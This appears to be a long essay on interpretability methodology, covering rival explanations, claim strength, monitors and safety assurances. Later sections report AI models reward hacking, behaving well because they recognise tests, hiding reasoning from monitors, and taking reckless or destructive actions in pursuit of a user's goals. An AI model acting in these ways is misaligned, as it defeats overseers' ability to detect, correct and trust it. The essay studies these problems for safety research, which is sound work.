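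Other experiments have narrowed the claim without settling it. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads from two small Qwen2.5 models reduced them to guessing on synthetic sequences, while removing the same number of other heads did little, so candidate (a) looks right for that task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a mixed case. When the model has to add one to the normal answer, heads in a structure similar to an induction circuit pass on the function "+1" instead of a token.

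In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) took the last step in the template and subdivided the surviving account. Among candidate function vector heads in three Pythia models, "writers" support the right answer and "cancellers" suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing the writers lowered the log-probability margin of the right answer by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both barely changed it. A researcher who removed only the whole group would have concluded that it was irrelevant. Yin and Steinhardt's near-zero effect for induction heads could in principle hide a similar cancellation.

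### Where to look for a rival

Methods with different assumptions are probably the best source of real rivals. Function vectors, for example, came from a different method than the search for induction heads. That search used random tokens, which contain no task, so it could not have revealed a head that represents one.

Researchers can also produce more candidates by changing which prompts they search over. A standard circuit search averages over all the prompts for a task, so if a model handles two kinds of prompt differently, the search merges two mechanisms into one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* recommends grouping the prompts that seem to use the same mechanism, then searching within each group. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the circuits for individual drink-task prompts fell into families.

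Repeating a search with a new seed is easier but less productive. Most of the 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found were versions of one mechanism, so repetition is better for identifying the unstable parts of an explanation than for producing rivals. The researchers suggest keeping the connections that most runs select. Their transfer test can help tell real rivals from versions of the same mechanism, but it could miss accuracy differences smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

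A researcher can also search for a second circuit on purpose, as Chen and colleagues did with their penalty on reused connections. They minimised

$$L=L_{\text{fidelity}}+\lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}}+\lambda_c L_{\text{complete}}+\frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

The first three terms favour a circuit that does the task, is small, and leaves the rest of the model with little ability to do the task. In the last term, E is the set of all connections, R is the set of connections in the first circuit, and σ(lₑ) is roughly the probability of keeping connection e. If λₒ is too large, the search may pick connections that the intact model hardly relies on, so the second circuit has to pass the same checks as the first.

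A researcher can test every subset of a small group of neurons, as Yavuz did with groups of 12, so no penalty is needed. Half of each group were the neurons with the strongest measured effects. The rest were chosen using an estimate, so that neurons with weak individual effects had some chance of being included. But this search could not find an alternative made of neurons outside the group.

The last source of candidates is people who haven't seen the first explanation. If Chamberlin is right about researchers' "parental affection" for their own explanations, the team that proposed one will probably struggle to think of a rival. Another team could receive the model, the prompts and the raw results, and write down its own candidates before reading the first team's. This takes little work, although researchers trained in the same methods may well have the same idea.

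### When agreement counts for little

When two methods reach the same conclusion, they support it much less if they share an assumption that could have produced that conclusion. At least three of Olsson and colleagues' six arguments relied on the same measure of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt showed that this measure doesn't track few-shot accuracy, which weakened all three arguments as evidence about few-shot learning. Şahin and colleagues later found that the measure mostly reflects copying.

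The induction and function vector accounts also share an assumption, because both sides ranked only attention heads. Their agreement that a small set of heads matters is not evidence about the MLPs. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) also tested an MLP. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The paper therefore claims only that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, not that they matter more than MLPs.

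Before using a second method to confirm the first, a researcher should write down a result from the second that would contradict the first. If no such result is possible, the methods were guaranteed to agree, and their agreement adds no evidence.

### Can AI agents supply the rivals?

AI agents can propose hypotheses about a model's parts much faster than people can. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that uses a method similar to Chamberlin's. In each round it reads the latest results, states three to five hypotheses and chooses experiments to test them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls for each part of a circuit.

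The researchers gave the system circuits from six published analyses, and another model judged whether its explanations matched the human ones. The system did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model did when asked to explain a fixed set of results in one pass. These scores therefore provide no evidence that stating several hypotheses helped.

The scores are hard to interpret, however, because an agent that has read the first account is not working independently of it. Claude could list the heads of the drink-task circuit and their roles from memory, and for another task it guessed an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments. Memory doesn't fully explain the scores, because accuracy on the drink task fell sharply once shuffled data made up more than about 70% of the experimental results.

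Scoring an agent by its agreement with published work also penalises it for challenging that work, which is something we want here. One published analysis had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The agent's objection was reasonable, but the scoring method would have counted it as a mistake.

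They therefore also tried a score that needs no human explanation. If an agent has correctly grouped heads that do the same job, swapping weights between heads in a group should hardly change the model's output. Across five tasks, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, where higher is better, compared with 0.02 to 0.21 for the experts' groupings and −0.28 to −0.18 for random ones.

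Khan and colleagues avoided the memory problem by using circuits with planted mechanisms. Their agent considers one hypothesis at a time and thinks of another only if a test refutes the first, so it follows the method that Chamberlin wanted to replace. With the three strongest models, its hypotheses nearly always fitted its observations (1.94 out of 2 on a human rating). Its test plans scored lower, from 1.24 to 1.71. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code runs worked. Skipping the tests lowered the share of tasks the agent described correctly by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

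By mid-2026, agents had mainly recovered known or planted roles and made a few useful corrections. Both systems give one final explanation for each part, so neither study measured whether an agent can produce a complete rival. A researcher could easily ask for one by showing an agent the existing account and rewarding it only for an incompatible account that passes the same tests.

### Candidates that are probably wrong

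A long list of candidates is useful even though most of them will be false. *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* illustrates why with the question of whether advanced AIs will run an explicit search over possible actions or do "something weirder". The second option is more likely because it covers nearly everything, but for the same reason it predicts almost nothing. The essay recommends stating many specific models and placing more trust in predictions that several independent ones share.

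"Something weirder" is the catch-all hypothesis again. A specific explanation, by contrast, can lead to a useful experiment even when it is wrong, as the induction account did.

The advice about shared predictions has limits. A commenter on the essay points out that in some areas a wide range of plausible models make very false predictions. In interpretability, some shared predictions are also trivial. Every serious account of the *Lion King* riddle has to end with "Scar", so agreement on that answer isn't evidence for any of them. Two accounts might also agree that the model can still name the film's main character after the 18 neurons are removed. That agreement makes the prediction safer to rely on, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between the accounts. Choosing requires Platt's kind of experiment, where the accounts predict different results.

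A longer list also lets more false explanations pass by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 20 candidates, exactly one of which is true, with a check that passes 90% of true explanations and 5% of false ones. On average, 0.9 true and 0.95 false candidates pass, so about half of those that pass are false. A second check with the same error rates, independent of the first, leaves an average of 0.81 true candidates and about 0.05 false ones. A long list therefore requires another round of testing on new data, which is usually practical.

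Wang's study of writers and cancellers used 192 prompts to shortlist 20 to 30 heads, 200 new pairs of prompts to assign their roles, and another 500 prompts to test those roles, correcting for multiple comparisons in the first two stages. Researchers who present only the surviving explanation should also report how many candidates they tested, because readers otherwise can't tell how easily one could have passed by luck.

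## How strong a claim does the evidence allow, and for which uses?

Researchers can run a sound experiment and still claim too much from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, had a language model compare 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method can establish. Typically, researchers had shown that changing some parts of a model changes its behaviour, then called those parts "the circuit" or wrote that they "encode" something.

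Some of this is convention, since "the circuit" may just mean the one the paper found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that depended only on such phrases, the share fell to 47%. Seven language models given the same instructions agreed only moderately, and the figure measures wording, not whether the findings are correct. Still, claims were no more carefully worded in the body of the papers than in the abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain the problem.

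### Five claims, from weak to strong

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Evidence of association shows whether two things occur together. Evidence from intervention shows whether changing one changes the other. Counterfactual evidence shows whether, in one particular case, the output would have been different if an activation had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next rung up.

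If a probe can predict a model's refusals of harmful requests from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model may not use the information the probe relies on. Joshi and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT in which removing the information that a part-of-speech probe relied on hardly affected the model's word predictions. If changing the layer's activations makes the model refuse more often, the layer can influence refusal on the tested prompts. It may still not be *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may disappear when someone uses a new jailbreak.

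Applied to the claims that researchers most often want to make about a part of a model, the ladder gives roughly this order:

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. This part matters here | Changing it changes the behaviour on the tested inputs, and changing random parts of equal size does not |
| 2. It carries this content | Activations from an input with different content change the answer as predicted, and activations from an input with the same content leave it alone |
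| 3. It performs this step | The researcher can say what the part receives and what it passes on, and can predict which later quantities a swap will change |
| 4. Nothing else does | The behaviour fails without the part on individual inputs, and a search that could have found another route finds none |
| 5. The same holds on new inputs | The earlier results recur on inputs that differ in ways likely to break the explanation |

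The fourth claim combines necessity and uniqueness. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual and consider strict evidence for it exceptionally hard to get, because the researcher needs a model of what stays fixed when the part changes. This seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, since a network has no hidden causes and a researcher can therefore rerun the prompt with one activation changed and see what would have happened.

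Whether a component is necessary depends on what else may change when it is removed. GPT-2 Small performs almost as well on the drink task without its three main name-copying heads, because backup heads compensate. The three heads are therefore not necessary if the backups can respond, but they may be necessary if the researcher freezes the backups. Anyone who claims that the heads are necessary has to specify which experiment they mean. Neither experiment is enough to show that an explanation is unique, because uniqueness is a claim about all the alternatives in some stated class.

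The fifth claim is about the range of inputs an explanation covers, so it can accompany any of the others. "These neurons matter for riddles about films" may be better supported than "these neurons perform the second step of this riddle", and more useful. Joshi and colleagues give examples of results that failed to carry over, such as edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. No test covers every new input, so the claim should specify which inputs it is meant to cover.

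### Realists and pragmatists

Researchers also disagree about how many of these claims they need. Realists want to know which algorithm the model actually runs, so they need at least the third claim and usually the fourth. Pragmatists are satisfied with an explanation that helps them predict and control the model.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a pragmatic shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which stand in for a larger safety goal.

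Van Fraassen, who raised the bad lot objection, takes this attitude towards scientific theories. He holds that a theory only has to get the observable facts right, and that scientists can accept such a theory without believing what it says about anything unobservable. Someone who takes this view of an SAE can use its features to organise observations and steer the model, while leaving open whether the features are the model's own concepts.

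Pragmatism makes some arguments unnecessary, but rival explanations still matter. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that separates honest replies from lies, and pushing the activations along it makes the model more honest. If the honest replies in the test conversations happened to be formal and the lies casual, "this direction tracks honesty" and "this direction tracks formality" predict the same results on every test. Their predictions differ for formal lies, which are the most important ones for a lie detector to catch.

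Joshi and colleagues point out that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. A pragmatist can rightly answer that a proxy that includes formal lies would be better, but someone first has to think of formality as a rival explanation. So the pragmatist needs rivals as much as the realist does, though for a different reason.

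Random testing is a poor substitute for thinking of rival explanations. If two explanations disagree on one input in 10,000, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of showing no difference between them. In safety work, the rare inputs are often the ones that matter, because a model with a hidden aim may behave normally except in situations its testers never created.

The realist can also ask for too much. If two explanations agree about every possible input and intervention, nothing practical depends on which is true. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. They therefore recommend claiming only what all explanations consistent with the evidence have in common. This seems the best policy for a researcher with one explanation, provided the researcher has tried to find a test that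 would distinguish it from others.

### Reporting what is still uncertain

A researcher could report a confidence set, which contains every candidate explanation that a test did not reject. If the true explanation is among the candidates and the test wrongly rejects it no more than 5% of the time, the set will contain it at least 95% of the time. The researcher can also use the set to find risky inputs, where its members predict different outputs and nobody should rely on just one. When they all predict the same output, it doesn't matter which is right.

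The condition about the candidates is the main obstacle, because of the bad lot problem. A set may have only one member because the test was demanding or because the list of candidates was very short, and the reader can't tell which from the set alone. A complete list is likely to leave too many members, and a set of 45,500 readings is useless unless the researcher can summarise what they share.

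The alternative is to give each explanation a posterior probability. Suppose the film reading of the Lion King neurons and the rival idea that they help with any second step each start at 0.3, leaving 0.4 for all unlisted explanations. A new experiment then gives a result that had a probability of 0.9 under the film reading and 0.3 under its rival. If the result had a probability of 0.1 under the unlisted explanations, the probability of the film reading rises to about 0.68. If the result had a probability of 0.8 under them, it rises only to about 0.40.

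An honest researcher would report that whole range. Running the same experiment on more prompts makes the result itself more certain, but it doesn't show what the unlisted explanations predict. The starting probabilities are also a matter of judgment, so two careful researchers may publish different posteriors from the same data.

An easier step is to repeat the whole analysis with other seeds, prompts and settings, and report how often each conclusion appears. A team that had found just one of Mahale's circuits would have seen that its result was unstable. However, a stable conclusion can still be an artefact.

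AI companies mostly express this kind of uncertainty in words. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers can see from such wording that the assessment changed, but not how much any one piece of evidence contributed.

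### What a monitor needs

A monitor flags a model's behaviour for someone to check or block. Researchers can judge the monitor by its error rates, even if they don't know why it works.

For example, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that doesn't use an explanation of the model's internals. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

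Those numbers are enough to decide whether the monitor is worth using. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then in 100,000 conversations the monitor would flag about 78 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. It may still be useful if flags can be checked quickly, but not if each one takes an investigator an hour. However, the figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both the monitor and that classifier missed.

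Monitors that read activations can meet the same standard. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded instead of doing the task. The title's claim that models "know" is much stronger than a monitor needs. A probe might still catch most cheating even if it responded to mentions of test files rather than to the model's knowledge that it was cheating.

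Explaining what a probe responds to has some value even when its error rates are known. Those rates describe the inputs on which somebody measured them, and the explanation helps predict when they will change, and therefore which new cases to test. For example, a cheating probe that responds to test files would miss cheating that doesn't involve them.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that some uses require more of the explanation to be right than others. A linear classifier works equally well on any reversible linear mixture of the true features, so the researcher doesn't need to have separated them. Steering a model requires at least the right group of directions. Editing a single fact requires the individual features, because changing a mixture would change other facts too.

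### What an assurance needs

The claim that a model has no hidden aim covers everything the model does. An explanation can be correct about 95% of the model's processing and still miss an aim in the other 5%. Researchers also cannot directly measure how often such claims are wrong, because they have no collection of models known to have developed hidden aims naturally and have to use models with planted aims instead.

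The results with planted behaviours suggest that an audit that finds nothing may be only weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Even with the best tool in AuditBench, an agent identified the planted behaviour in only 58% of runs. If a model has a 5% chance of having a hidden aim, and an audit with a 58% detection rate and no false alarms finds nothing, that chance falls to about 2.2%. With a 95% detection rate, it would fall to about 0.3%.

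A monitor with the same 58% detection rate would be much more useful. If a model misbehaved three times and the monitor's misses were independent, the monitor would catch at least one incident 93% of the time. Repeating the audit three times would help less, because a tool that misses an aim once will probably miss it again for the same reason.

An assurance therefore has to combine different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. The argument has four parts: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how the company trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Taken separately, two of the parts support "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely".

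Four such arguments support "very unlikely" only to the extent that they can fail independently. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, in which a model represents its situation as a test, may be more common than Anthropic believes. If models behave well because they recognise tests, the alignment assessment and the good record of earlier models that passed similar assessments are both weaker evidence than they look.

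### Current practice at AI companies

Anthropic's interpretability team has recently prioritised uses that don't depend on a complete explanation. It used to concentrate on fully understanding a network's mechanisms, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

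The urgency comes from a weakness in the older method of reading what a model writes while it reasons. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As for the alternatives, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with their "efficacy and limits" still "poorly understood".

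*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder, a method for turning activations into text. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two copies could, in principle, settle on wording that the second decodes correctly but a person misunderstands.

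Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated its situation as a test without saying so.

Anthropic also investigated unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises the system card's section on white-box methods, which examine a model's internals. It reports that the researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which features influenced the output. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes the main control, in which Anthropic suppressed internal signs that the model recognised a test and checked whether its behaviour changed.

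This control matters because it intervenes on the model instead of relying on an association, but some results are more informative than others. If the model behaves worse after the suppression, and suppressing random features equally strongly doesn't have the same effect, its good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test. If nothing changes, the good behaviour may be genuine, but the researchers may instead have mislabelled the features, or the model may also represent the test somewhere else. Researchers therefore need something close to the fourth claim in the table to conclude that the good behaviour is genuine, but only the second to conclude that it depended partly on recognising the test.

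A later conclusion depends even more on how researchers label features. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The card's summary cites interpretability analyses and adds that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". Whether the model is aware affects the remedy, because clearer instructions might prevent a misunderstanding but are less likely to prevent a knowing violation.

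An obvious rival explanation is that the activations represent the action as destructive rather than forbidden. Deleting a folder is destructive even when the user has asked for it. Researchers could compare the model's activations when it deletes the same files with and without permission. If the signal were equally strong in both cases, "transgressive" would be the wrong label. Even if the label were right, researchers would need to intervene on the activations to establish that the awareness influences what the model does.

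Anthropic's team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Establishing this requires a counterfactual about a single event, such as whether the model would have attacked a system if it had not represented the system as part of a test. Researchers can rerun the event with that representation suppressed, but they can't calculate an error rate from one case. Rival explanations therefore matter more in an investigation than they do for a monitor.

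### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Some critics think researchers should largely stop looking for mechanisms. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't make forecasts by tracking individual molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

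Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past results in the field. Google DeepMind spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the parts it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried another dataset. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead, which works with patterns across many neurons, and they advise planning on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will fail.

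Part of this argument is persuasive, and Anthropic's change of priorities moves partly towards it. The point about unusual cases is especially strong against assurances, because a hidden aim may appear in the very case an explanation omits. It is weaker against explanations of a single behaviour, such as how a model answers one riddle, because they don't have to summarise terabytes of weights.

Representation engineering also faces the problem of rival explanations. A direction that makes a model more honest on the tested conversations may still be a direction for formality, even if nobody calls it a mechanism. The May 2025 judgment that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent" is now out of date, since interpretability tools have contributed to audits before release and to monitors in production. But those successes support the pragmatists' approach more than the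 original ambition to reverse-engineer whole models.

Cammarata gives the most optimistic reply to the claim that networks are too tangled to interpret. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1. After improvements to the architecture that left the model's size and training data unchanged, Cammarata finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Some early failures may therefore have been due to the networks and tools used. But interpreting individual neurons doesn't explain a whole network in terms people can understand, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that such an explanation is possible.
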